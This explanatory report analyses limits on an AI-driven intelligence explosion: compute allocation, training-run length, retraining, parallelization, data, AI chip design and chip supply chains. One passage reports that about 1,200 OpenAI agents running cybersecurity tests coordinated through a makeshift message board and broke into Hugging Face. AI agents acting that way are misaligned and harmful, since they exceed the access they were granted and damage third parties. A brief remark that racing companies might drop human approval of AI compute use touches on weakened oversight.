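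These estimates also cast doubt on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research used a third as much computing power as training. If everything other than final runs counts as research, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research as on final training. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI separates "training" from "research". Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than computing power, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. A constant error in Whitfill and Wu's ratio would not change the estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would.

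The table compares spending on research and development with spending on serving customers.

| Company and period | Compute for research and development | Compute for serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | About $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion, including internal use of Claude | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users |

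The first two rows are Epoch AI's estimates from press reports. The last comes from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware analysis of that filing. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

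In an emergency or a race, a company could switch chips from serving customers to research. On these figures, Anthropic could have increased its compute for research and internal use by at most about half in early 2026, even if it had stopped serving customers. That one-time gain would be useful, but it is tiny compared with the thousandfold increases in labour that an explosion might involve.

The 2026 figure for Anthropic combines training and experiments with the internal use of Claude. A separate figure for internal use would help measure σ. As AI labour gets cheaper, a company should spend a growing share of its research budget on AI researchers if σ is above 1, or on experiments if σ is below 1, because experiments would then be holding it back. The 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute doesn't yet show which case applies, because the agents started from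 almost nothing and much of the increase may come from people learning to use them.

### Measuring the elasticity directly

Experiments could avoid many of the problems with company accounts. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve an algorithm, which would show how much research suffers when chips are scarce. They also suggest testing whether improvements that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would show whether researchers can get round the shortage with smaller tests. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

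AI agents could make such trials much easier to run. A laboratory could give the same problem to one agent or a thousand, with a small or large budget for experiments, and repeat each combination many times. People are too expensive for a trial on that scale, and they remember what they learned in earlier runs. The results would still apply only to the kinds of problem tested and to agents with similar abilities.

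METR (2026) has developed a measure that could help, called the expenditure horizon. It compares AI systems on optimisation problems that people have already worked on extensively, and shows how results improve as spending rises. The costs include both labour and computing power for experiments, so the chips an agent uses count towards its spending. To estimate σ, researchers would also need to vary the two kinds of spending separately.

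The most important test, whether a small experiment predicts what will happen in the largest models, is also the hardest to arrange, because it requires training a model at that size. Ho and Whitfill point out that very few organisations have enough computing power to do this. Those that do would have to use chips that could otherwise go to their own next model.

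## How much do waiting times, coordination and missing data slow research down?

A company with all the chips and researchers it wanted would still have to wait for its models to finish training. Leading models take three months or more to train, and Chan and colleagues think training is probably the most important of the slow processes in AI research. They add that there is no direct evidence of how much such processes would hold back an acceleration.

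### Why training takes months

Extra chips can't finish a training run instantly, because its steps must happen in order. In each step, the training software calculates how to adjust the model's billions of internal numbers to better predict a batch of text, then makes the adjustment. The next step's calculation starts from the adjusted numbers.

A training run with 500,000 steps of 15 seconds each lasts 87 days. More chips can shorten each step by sharing the batch among them, but only until passing results between chips takes up most of each step. Developers can also use larger batches and fewer steps, although beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch adds little. Erdil (2024) estimated that these delays would stop training runs from growing beyond about 2 × 10^31 calculations, a limit he called the "latency wall". He thought much larger batches might get past it.

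In 2025, Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. But a company that starts a long training run commits itself to the methods available at the time, and a rival that starts later can use better ones. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) therefore concluded that runs would probably last less than 14 or 15 months. Using newer data, Epoch AI lowered the limit to about nine months and expected leading developers to reach it around 2027.

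A short calculation gives the same limit. Suppose a company must finish its model by a fixed date but can choose when to start. A training run of length T gets T units of computing time, but its methods and chips are T old when it ends. If their combined efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, the run's effective compute is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar. Together, these raise efficiency about 4.05 times a year, so g is ln 4.05, or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

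The same formula implies that if software progress became ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall to about a month, because any longer run would be out of date before it finished. Three months is therefore a poor guide to how long companies would wait during an explosion.

### How much retraining slows the loop

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates how much the need to shorten training runs delays acceleration. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. In Davidson's median case, software has to double about five times before software research moves twice as fast. The company needs a sixth doubling to halve its training time as well, so acceleration takes about 20%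 longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two, so retraining slows the fastest explosions most.

The delay is longer if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Davidson modelled this in a spreadsheet where software efficiency at first doubles about once a month. The table shows how many months pass before the equations reach infinity.

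| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson concludes that a software explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training a model still takes three months when the explosion begins. He allows an exception for large improvements that don't require retraining, such as making a finished model much cheaper to run.

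Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far improvements made after training can go. Ord expects the fastest improvements to run out quickly. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, but Ord thinks repeated redesigns are very unlikely to lead to an explosion if the underlying model never changes. Improvements after training could keep progress going between training runs, but they probably couldn't replace those runs for long.

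### Why the rounds have to keep getting shorter

Ord's rule that a minimum generation time keeps growth from reaching infinity follows from a broader theorem about improvement in separate rounds. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit. If only finitely many rounds are complete by some date, and each added a finite amount, the total is still finite.

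Rounds that each took half as long as the last would satisfy the condition on time. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on would also shrink towards zero, but they would fail the condition because their sum grows without limit. In the table's invented examples, AI capability starts at 1 and the first round takes three months.

| Length of each round | What each round does | Capability after 1, 2 and 3 years |
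|---|---|---|
| Always three months | Adds 1 | 5, 9, 13 |
| Always three months | Doubles capability | 16, 256, 4,096 |
| Always three months | Multiplies capability by 2, then 4, then 8 and so on | 1,024, then about 7 × 10^10, then about 3 × 10^23 |
| Half as long as the last | Adds 1 | Infinite after six months |

The last loop makes the smallest gains per round in the table, but it still reaches infinity because its rounds become so short. The third loop never reaches infinity, although it makes far larger gains per round. Growth can therefore be extremely fast even with a fixed generation time.

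Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI was shortening the rounds, then settle into a much faster exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally level off as capability approached some ceiling. The pace in the middle of this sequence would depend heavily on the shortest round. If every round brought a 10% gain, three-month rounds would raise capability by 46% a year, while one-week rounds would raise it about 140-fold. (A one-week round might of course bring less than 10%.)

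This matters more in practice than whether an equation reaches infinity. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. Growth rates alone can mislead, since monthly growth could rise from 10% to 20% to 30% and keep rising that way forever without reaching infinity.

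### Dividing the work

Companies can shorten some waits by running more experiments at once, but only if they can divide the work sensibly. A second identical factory doubles the number of goods produced, but a second research team adds little if it makes the same discovery as the first. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) bases a model on this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

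Trammell imagines engineers trying to double the speed at which a factory makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls this kind of tool parallelization technology, a term that also covers methods for coordinating teams of AI agents. The parallelization technology available at any moment limits how much research effort a project can use.

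The usual growth equations have no such ceiling. They allow for some duplicated work, but each doubling of the research staff raises the pace by the same proportion, whether the staff numbers a hundred or a hundred million. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past. If so, the historical record says little about what happens when researchers are abundant. He describes three cases that could follow full automation, even where the standard model predicts an explosion:

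- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, progress accelerates just as the standard model predicts.
- If it improves faster than the technology being researched but more slowly than research effort grows, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but cannot keep progress accelerating.

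Suppose r, the returns to research effort, is 1.2. Research effort then has to rise by about 78% with each doubling of software quality to keep the growth rate constant. An AI workforce that doubles along with the software more than meets this requirement. But if a company could keep only 100,000 of its AI researchers usefully busy, that number would have to rise by 78% with each doubling. If it rose by only 50%, progress would slow down despite the favourable value of r.

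Nobody has measured how fast this number could rise. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could see when additional agents began to duplicate each other's work, and how far better coordination tools postponed that point. However, a large group would use up the easy improvements sooner, so the additional agents might achieve less even if they coordinated perfectly. Researchers could reduce this problem by instead measuring how long each group took to reach the same target.

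### Would AI copies coordinate better than people?

AI researchers would have some advantages over human ones. A new copy can start with everything another copy knows about a project, while a new employee needs months to learn it. Copies can exchange code and experimental records directly, and Trammell adds that they presumably wouldn't leave to found a competing company. He expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. That number would still have a limit, which the workforce could reach if it kept growing fast enough.

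Copies also tend to share blind spots. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI models are much less varied than a human team of the same size, although he expects that developers will eventually be able to make them more varied than people.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will improve itself, but that more and more of the extra effort will be wasted as companies add agents. A researcher can benefit from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage agents to run into the same problem soon, because similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. He therefore expects progress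 to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

The argument for a limit on human managers is convincing as long as people assign the tasks. It is less clear that AI managers would face a similar limit at similar numbers of agents, since an AI system can read every agent's results and a person can't. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, coordinated without a manager through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This shows that current agents can cooperate on a large scale, but breaking into a computer system has a clearer goal than most research, and nobody has reported how much of the agents' work was redundant.

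### Where the feedback comes from

Even well-coordinated researchers have to test their ideas. Software can often check a program or a formal proof within seconds, so a model that attempts millions of problems in effect produces its own training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028, which makes this other source of data increasingly important.

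A biologist who wants to know how a molecule affects a cell usually has to make the molecule, add it to living cells and wait. A robot learning to pick up fragile objects can move only as fast as its motors allow, and somebody has to replace whatever it breaks. Simulations can provide much faster practice, but they help only as far as they match reality, and checking that takes real experiments. In such fields, another million AI researchers could generate far more ideas than anyone could test.

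AI research is closer to coding, because agents can change a training program and quickly measure the result. Lambert doubts that this is enough. An agent can lower a model's average prediction error without making the model more useful to people. He says over 90% of the difficulty in refining a model after its main training is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and no single score is a good measure of that.

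Lambert also recalls the excitement about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, when he was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022. AutoML never changed his job, though today's agents can do far more than those tools. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled came after his essay, but it doesn't refute him, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where he expects automation to do best.

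### Could AI run out of good data?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research. For example, developers have many examples of computer code but few of good judgement about which research to pursue. Forethought expects that once AI can do the research, a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

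The paper argues that the quantity of data is not a major concern, because better software gets the same capability from less computing power and data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Data quality is a harder problem. AI companies have improved their data partly by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate their work, but these methods become less useful once AI is better than the experts. The AI then has to create better examples than any it has seen, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and training its successor on the answer.

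Early in an explosion, AI would also lack training data about its own inventions. Today's models are so good at working with the transformer because they learned from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote about it. If AI invented a replacement, it would at first have only a few papers to learn from, which wouldn't be enough for systems that need far more examples than people do. Forethought calls this extra burden a "paradigm tax". Developers could have AI generate the missing examples, or could avoid the need for them by inventing methods that learn from less data.

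Forethought argues that these delays would affect every stage about equally. If the next three improvements would have taken eight, six and four months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take twelve, nine and six, so progress is slower but still accelerates. The argument depends on the proportional delay staying roughly constant. If good examples became harder to make as AI moved further beyond human ability, later steps could be slowed proportionally more than earlier ones, and the acceleration might disappear. Forethought suggests this may be less of a problem because developers can often set a difficult problem and check the answer without being able to solve it themselves, though that is easier in mathematics than in choosing a research programme.

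Forethought's case for the rest of the economy depends on a breakthrough in learning methods. Today's methods would need an enormous number of examples to learn every job, but an AI that was superhuman at AI research might invent one that learned as efficiently as people do. Companies could then gather enough data in a few months. Forethought expects such a method to work outside the data centre because learning methods transfer much better than trained models. For example, AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, although a model trained on chess plays Go poorly. This is a good reply to the claim that AI would need decades of recordings from every workplace. However, even an AI that learned this efficiently couldn't know the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

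### Which limits AI could remove

Coordination is probably the easiest of these limits for AI to relax. Methods of organising agents are mostly software, and a company can test them repeatedly on the agents it already has. Trammell cautions that finding better methods is itself research, with its own sequence of steps, so the limit might not rise as fast as the workforce grows.

AI could also shorten training considerably by making it more efficient, but efficiency gains used to shorten a run can't also make the model more capable. Eventually the length of a run would depend mainly on how quickly chips can complete one step and pass on the result. Shortening runs further would then require faster hardware, so the slower chip loops would hold back the software loop. The minimum length of a useful training run would therefore limit a software explosion for longer than coordination or data would.

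In biology and robotics, better AI could reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing more informative ones, but it could do much less to shorten each experiment.

Smarter AI would not by itself remove the limits that people choose to keep. Lambert expects company leaders to keep deciding which projects get chips, and thinks they are unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of computing power for research without supervision. He considers this a small source of delay today. It would become a larger one if AI could plan an experiment in minutes but had to wait a week for approval, though a company in a close race might stop requiring it.

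## How fast could AI improve chip design?

If a software explosion ran short of computing power, better chips would ease the shortage. They would also shorten training runs. Chip designers do nearly all of their work on computers, so AI could take over much of it long before robots could run a factory. But factories would still have to manufacture the chips that AI designed.

### From architecture to volume production

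Architects first decide what a chip should contain, including how many arithmetic units and how much memory. Engineers then write a register-transfer level (RTL) description, which specifies how data moves through the circuit at each clock tick. Software converts this description into logic gates, and layout engineers decide where everything goes and how the wires run. Throughout, verification engineers search for errors with simulations and formal proofs. Finally, the company sends the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

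The durations in the table are rough figures for a large chip on an advanced manufacturing process, and the design steps overlap.

| Step | Kind of work | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Cognitive | 3 to 12 months |
| RTL and verification | Cognitive, with heavy simulation | 1 to 2 years |
| Layout | Cognitive, with heavy simulation | 6 to 12 months |
| Making the first chips | Physical | 3 to 5 months |
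| Testing and correcting them | Both | 3 to 12 months |
| First batches in volume | Physical | 3 to 5 months |

Suppose a chip takes 36 months, 24 for design and 12 for physical work. If AI did the design work ten times faster, the chip would take 14.4 months, and even instant design would leave the 12 months of physical work. Companies can start the next design while the factory makes the current chip, so new chips could arrive more often than once a year. However, engineers who start early can't use what they would have learned from testing the current chip.

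Engineers can fix a mistake found in simulation by editing the design, but if they find it in the first chips, the company may also need to manufacture the chips again. That can take more time than AI saved by finishing the design early. AI that found more errors before tape-out, when the design is sent to the factory, could therefore be more useful than AI that wrote designs faster.

Google's AI chips, called TPUs, show how long the later steps can take. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) gives tape-out dates of August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022 for the layouts of three TPUs. Google announced those chips publicly about 36, 27 and 19 months later. It may have used them internally before then, so the physical work probably took less time than these gaps suggest.

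### The dispute over AlphaChip

The best-known use of AI in chip design is AlphaChip, which Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped create at Google. It places macros, the large blocks of a chip such as memory arrays. Poor placement lengthens the wires, which makes a chip slower and wastes power, and there are too many possible arrangements to try them all. AlphaChip places the macros one at a time and learns from a score based on wire length and crowding. In *Nature* in 2021, its creators claimed that it could match or beat human layouts in under six hours.

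Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the first of the three TPUs, 15 in the second and 25 in the third, and later used seven in a general-purpose processor. Goldie and colleagues say AlphaChip's advantage over human experts grew with each TPU. The chip company MediaTek has announced that it uses an extended version of AlphaChip.

Independent researchers have not been able to confirm that AlphaChip beats older methods. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) compared it with human experts and with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout. The method keeps every change that improves the score and, especially early on, some that make it worse, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre layout.

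Goldie and colleagues objected that the original testers had not let AlphaChip practise on other chips beforehand, which is its main advantage. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without practice to approach the results it could get in six hours with practice. Goldie and colleagues also said the testers had used 26 programs to gather experience instead of 512, stopped training too early and chosen designs for old manufacturing processes.

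The revised test answers most of these objections. Cheng and colleagues started from a trained model that Google had released, used 256 programs to gather experience, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs for a modern 7-nanometre process. Human experts and an improved version of simulated annealing still did better than AlphaChip, with much less computing power. According to Cheng and colleagues, the *Nature* paper showed that practice improved AlphaChip's speed and score, but did not show that it improved the finished chip's power use or performance. They could not fully reproduce the original work because some of its code and data were still unavailable in November 2025.

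Both sides have interests in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own invention, while Andrew Kahng helped develop one of the methods it reportedly beat. Igor Markov, another prominent critic, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. According to Goldie and colleagues, *Nature* investigated the complaints, found little to correct and published an addendum upholding the paper.

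Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are adequate for expensive chips. It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats the best alternative software, because Google's published internal comparisons were mostly with human designers. In a blind test in 2020, Google found that AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. But the software licences prohibit a public comparison, so nobody outside Google can check these results.

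Even if Google's claims are all correct, AlphaChip speeds up only one part of layout. Goldie and colleagues also say they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip's scores had passed those of human experts. The team's caution was reasonable, since a mistake might not appear until the chips came back from the factory.

### What AI agents can do now

AI has also begun to improve circuits directly. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests many versions of a program, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Engineers checked and accepted the change. DeepMind acknowledged that software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving. The example shows that AI can improve a highly optimised circuit, but the TPU would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

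Agents may do better if they don't write RTL from the start. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents first write something closer to an ordinary program, which other software converted into a circuit. The agents then refined the result at RTL. Across 11 tasks, the resulting circuits ran on average 2.6 times as fast as those that agents designed at RTL alone. The study compared two ways of using agents, so it doesn't show whether either beats a good engineer. The tests used FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture, although Ding and colleagues think the results depend little on the type of chip.

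Other work extends automation to more of the design chain. Earlier language-model systems mostly stopped at RTL, whereas *NL2GDS* (2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language description into a layout that a factory could manufacture. *Beacon* (2026) uses a team of agents to search for good combinations of hardware settings at the architecture stage. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), general-purpose coding agents run the whole design process for analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals such as radio waves. An agent writes a program that generates the layout, runs a simulator and the factory's design-rule checks, guesses why something failed and changes the program. The agent needs little preparation for any particular design tool.

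AI has already made simple chips much easier to design. *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026) describes a workshop in which 18 inexperienced high-school students worked in eight groups with a chat agent. In 90 minutes, every group designed a working chip that could produce a video signal. These designs were for a 130-nanometre process, which was advanced around 2001, and the analogue agents used a process of the same generation. Researchers can study these older processes openly, but factories keep the details of their best ones confidential. The students' success is therefore weak evidence that AI could design a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

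Commercial claims go much further than these results. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026), a review of language models in chip design, cites announcements from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the leading suppliers of design software. Cadence calls its product a "super agent" and says it is pioneering a new frontier. To show an acceleration, a supplier would have to compare complete chips developed with and without such a product, both on how long they took and on any errors that appeared after tape-out.

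The start-up Nova Silicon wants to remove people from chip design. Writing on the company's behalf, Li (2026) argues in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* that only fully autonomous AI would transform the field, because the speed of design would then depend on the model and no longer on a person. This is a good argument about the potential of automation, and it follows the same logic as Amdahl's law, but it is not evidence that Nova Silicon can fully automate chip design.

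### Harder to find, but still very rewarding

Progress in chips has required a rapidly growing research effort. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The same data show unusually high returns to research. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times. Research increased 18-fold over the same period, or about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of research came with about five doublings of transistors.

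These two results are compatible because they measure different things. Research had to increase 18-fold to keep the *percentage* growth rate constant, while chips improved by five doublings each time research doubled. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a note on the research, objects to the word "harder" for this reason. After about 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would therefore add over 30 million times as much density as the first had, so it is not surprising that more researchers were needed.

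The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), compares chips with other fields. It uses the growth equation from the software loop with λ set to 1, so the returns to research effort, r, equal 1/β.

| Field | Yearly growth | Yearly fall in growth per researcher | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 35% | 7% | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy (productivity) | 1.5% | 5% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
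| Corn yields | 1.4% | 10% | 7.2 | 0.1 |

Growth per researcher fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though each doubling of quality reduced it much less for chips. Bloom and colleagues explain that demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept expanding their research. Chips therefore went through many more doublings, and the small losses added up.

The need for more researchers matters less if better chips can meet it by running more AI researchers. With r at 5, research effort has to double only once for every five doublings of chip quality. An AI workforce that doubled with each doubling of computing power would grow five times as fast as necessary to keep chips improving at the same rate. This is also why hardware research has such a strong effect in some models of economic growth.

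The estimate of five for r is uncertain. Bloom and colleagues' narrowest measure of industry-wide research rose 8-fold, which would make r about seven, and their broadest rose 26-fold, which would make it a little under five. They also counted transistors, while AI developers care about computing power per dollar. A chip with twice as many transistors may cost more and may not do twice as much useful work. Davidson and colleagues' similar figure of five is for computing power per dollar.

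### What thinking alone could achieve

The historical returns came from spending on test wafers, prototype machines, measuring equipment and factory time, as well as on researchers. Bloom and colleagues divided research budgets by the wages of skilled workers, so their "number of researchers" is how many people the money could have hired. If AI multiplied only the researchers, spending on everything else would not grow with them.

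In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to correct for this. They assume human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, which lowers r from five to three. They then double it to six, because developers can use better chips to train cleverer AI as well as to run more copies. Finally, they reduce it to about four because researchers will already have found some of the easy improvements. Some experts would lower it again because they think present chip technology is approaching its limits, but they still expect r to be comfortably above 1.

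This estimate is more robust than the one for software. Without the doubling for cleverer AI, r would be about 2 for chips but below 1 for software. But the 60% is an assumption, and the calculation treats thinking as a good substitute for everything else. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and thinking had a weight of 60%, unlimited AI researchers with no extra equipment could make chip research only 2.5 times as fast. Nobody seems to have measured this elasticity for chips. A value that low is plausible for manufacturing research, where new ideas need physical tests, but less so for circuit design.

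Davidson and colleagues point out that the returns from different loops add up, so chip research doesn't have to sustain an acceleration alone. If a doubling of AI labour improved software by 0.7 doublings and chips by another 0.7, the AI workforce would grow by 1.4 doublings. Progress could then accelerate even though neither loop was strong enough by itself. But the chips would contribute only after a factory had made them, so the acceleration would begin more slowly than the sum suggests.

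### New designs and new manufacturing processes

A better design for an existing manufacturing process can go into production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 12 months to make as many new chips as there are existing AI chips. They base this on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has recently doubled about once a year.

A better chip design raises total computing power gradually, because older chips stay in use. Suppose a new design is twice as fast and the number of chips doubles each year. After one year, half the chips are new, and total computing power is 50% higher than it would have been with the old design. After two years, it is 75% higher. A developer could benefit sooner by reserving the first new chips for its largest training runs.

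A new manufacturing process takes years to develop. Engineers have to find materials and machine settings that work together through hundreds of steps, and they have to send wafers through the factory to learn whether most of the chips work. New lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, can take even longer. ASML shipped its first pre-production machines using extreme ultraviolet light in 2010, but chipmakers did not use the technology in volume until around 2019. AI could suggest better experiments and simulate some of them, but the rest would still have to wait for wafers to come out of the factory. Making lithography machines in large numbers is a further problem.

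This difference weakens the case for a fast chip loop. The number of transistors on a chip rose mainly because manufacturers learned to make them smaller, so the high returns that Bloom and colleagues found came largely from manufacturing research, which is the slow kind. A designer who has to use an existing process can arrange the transistors better, remove waste or specialise the chip for AI, but can't fit many more transistors into the same area. These changes may bring large gains, especially if AI designs the chip and the software together, but the record of Moore's law doesn't show how many such gains remain or how quickly they would run out.

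### The physical ceilings

Present chip technology has room for roughly two more orders of magnitude in energy efficiency. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the limit by adding up the energy that a chip uses to switch its transistors and to send signals along its wires. The middle result of a simulation with many plausible values for each was 2.9 × 10^14 calculations per joule, using 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, achieved about 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 200-fold improvement. The plausible range is 50-fold to 1,000-fold, and newer chips have already achieved part of that improvement.

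Smaller transistors can provide only some of this improvement. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, about the width of three silicon atoms. Designers would then need other sources of improvement, such as shorter wires or lower voltages.

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, sets a much more distant ceiling. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost information has to leave as heat. At room temperature, this takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Ordinary calculations erase bits constantly. For example, adding two 8-bit numbers gives one 8-bit result, which isn't enough to recover the original pair. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting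 Effective Physical Limits?*, allow about ten erasures for each calculation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. They estimate that today's chips manage about 10^13, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each calculation backwards, could in principle go beyond this limit.

A fast chip loop could reach the nearer ceiling, a 200-fold improvement, quite soon. That is between seven and eight doublings, which would take about 15 years at one doubling every two years, or about 18 months at ten times that pace. The remaining four or so orders of magnitude would require a different kind of chip, and therefore new manufacturing processes, which are slow to develop.

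Neither ceiling directly limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues note that energy is only a small part of the cost of computation, so manufacturers could keep lowering chip prices after efficiency stops improving. Electricity would then make up a growing share of the cost, and more computing would require more power stations.

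## What limits how fast chips, data centres and power can be added?

AI companies can add computing power only as fast as the slowest step in a long supply chain allows. ASML makes the machines that print circuits, and TSMC uses them to make processors. Other companies make the memory, which TSMC packages together with the processors. The finished chips then need a building, electricity and financing. Memory was probably the tightest constraint in late 2026, although several other parts of the chain were also short.

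### Lithography machines

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML sold 17 of them between July and September, at an average price of about €240 million, and that ASML expects its EUV revenue to rise by more than 45% in 2026.

ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output in both 2027 and 2028. It had already announced a 30% increase for 2028 and is now looking for ways to add more, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

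Chip capacity grows more slowly than ASML's sales because it depends on all the machines in use, not only the new ones. Suppose chipmakers have about 350 EUV machines, which is a rough guess. ASML adds 17 a quarter, or 68 a year, which increases the total by about 19%. Even if ASML doubled its output overnight, the total would grow by only about 39% in the following year.

Chipmakers can also get more output from the machines they already own. ASML earned €3.29 billion in the quarter from servicing and upgrading installed equipment, according to Market Business News' *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. But an upgrade helps only if the rest of the factory can keep pace. The same article notes that interest in future orders doesn't guarantee sales. ASML has to hire staff and commission parts years ahead, and if customers change their plans, it is left with capacity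 it can't use.

### Chip factories

TSMC makes the processors for almost all leading AI chips, and it is building faster than ever. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way and will spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Reaching even $60 billion would require 40% more spending in the fourth quarter than in the third.

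In October, TSMC announced another factory in Tainan for its 3-nanometre process, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That is only 15 to 20 months after the announcement, although TSMC may have begun preparing earlier, and it already has factories and suppliers in the city. At its second Arizona factory, TSMC has finished the building and is installing the machines, but volume production will not start until the third quarter of 2027, at least nine months after the building was finished.

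TSMC expects capacity for its newest generation, the 2-nanometre family, to more than double in 2027 (聯合新聞網, *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*, 2026). The increase is so large partly because the process is new. The company's total sales will grow by about 44% in 2026, and some of that growth will come from customers moving to more expensive chips. ASML's chief executive says leading chipmakers expect demand for their products to exceed supply until at least 2028.

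### Memory and packaging

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data unless it has very fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this by stacking memory chips. South Korea's SK hynix has nearly half the market, according to estimates by the bank Nomura cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026).

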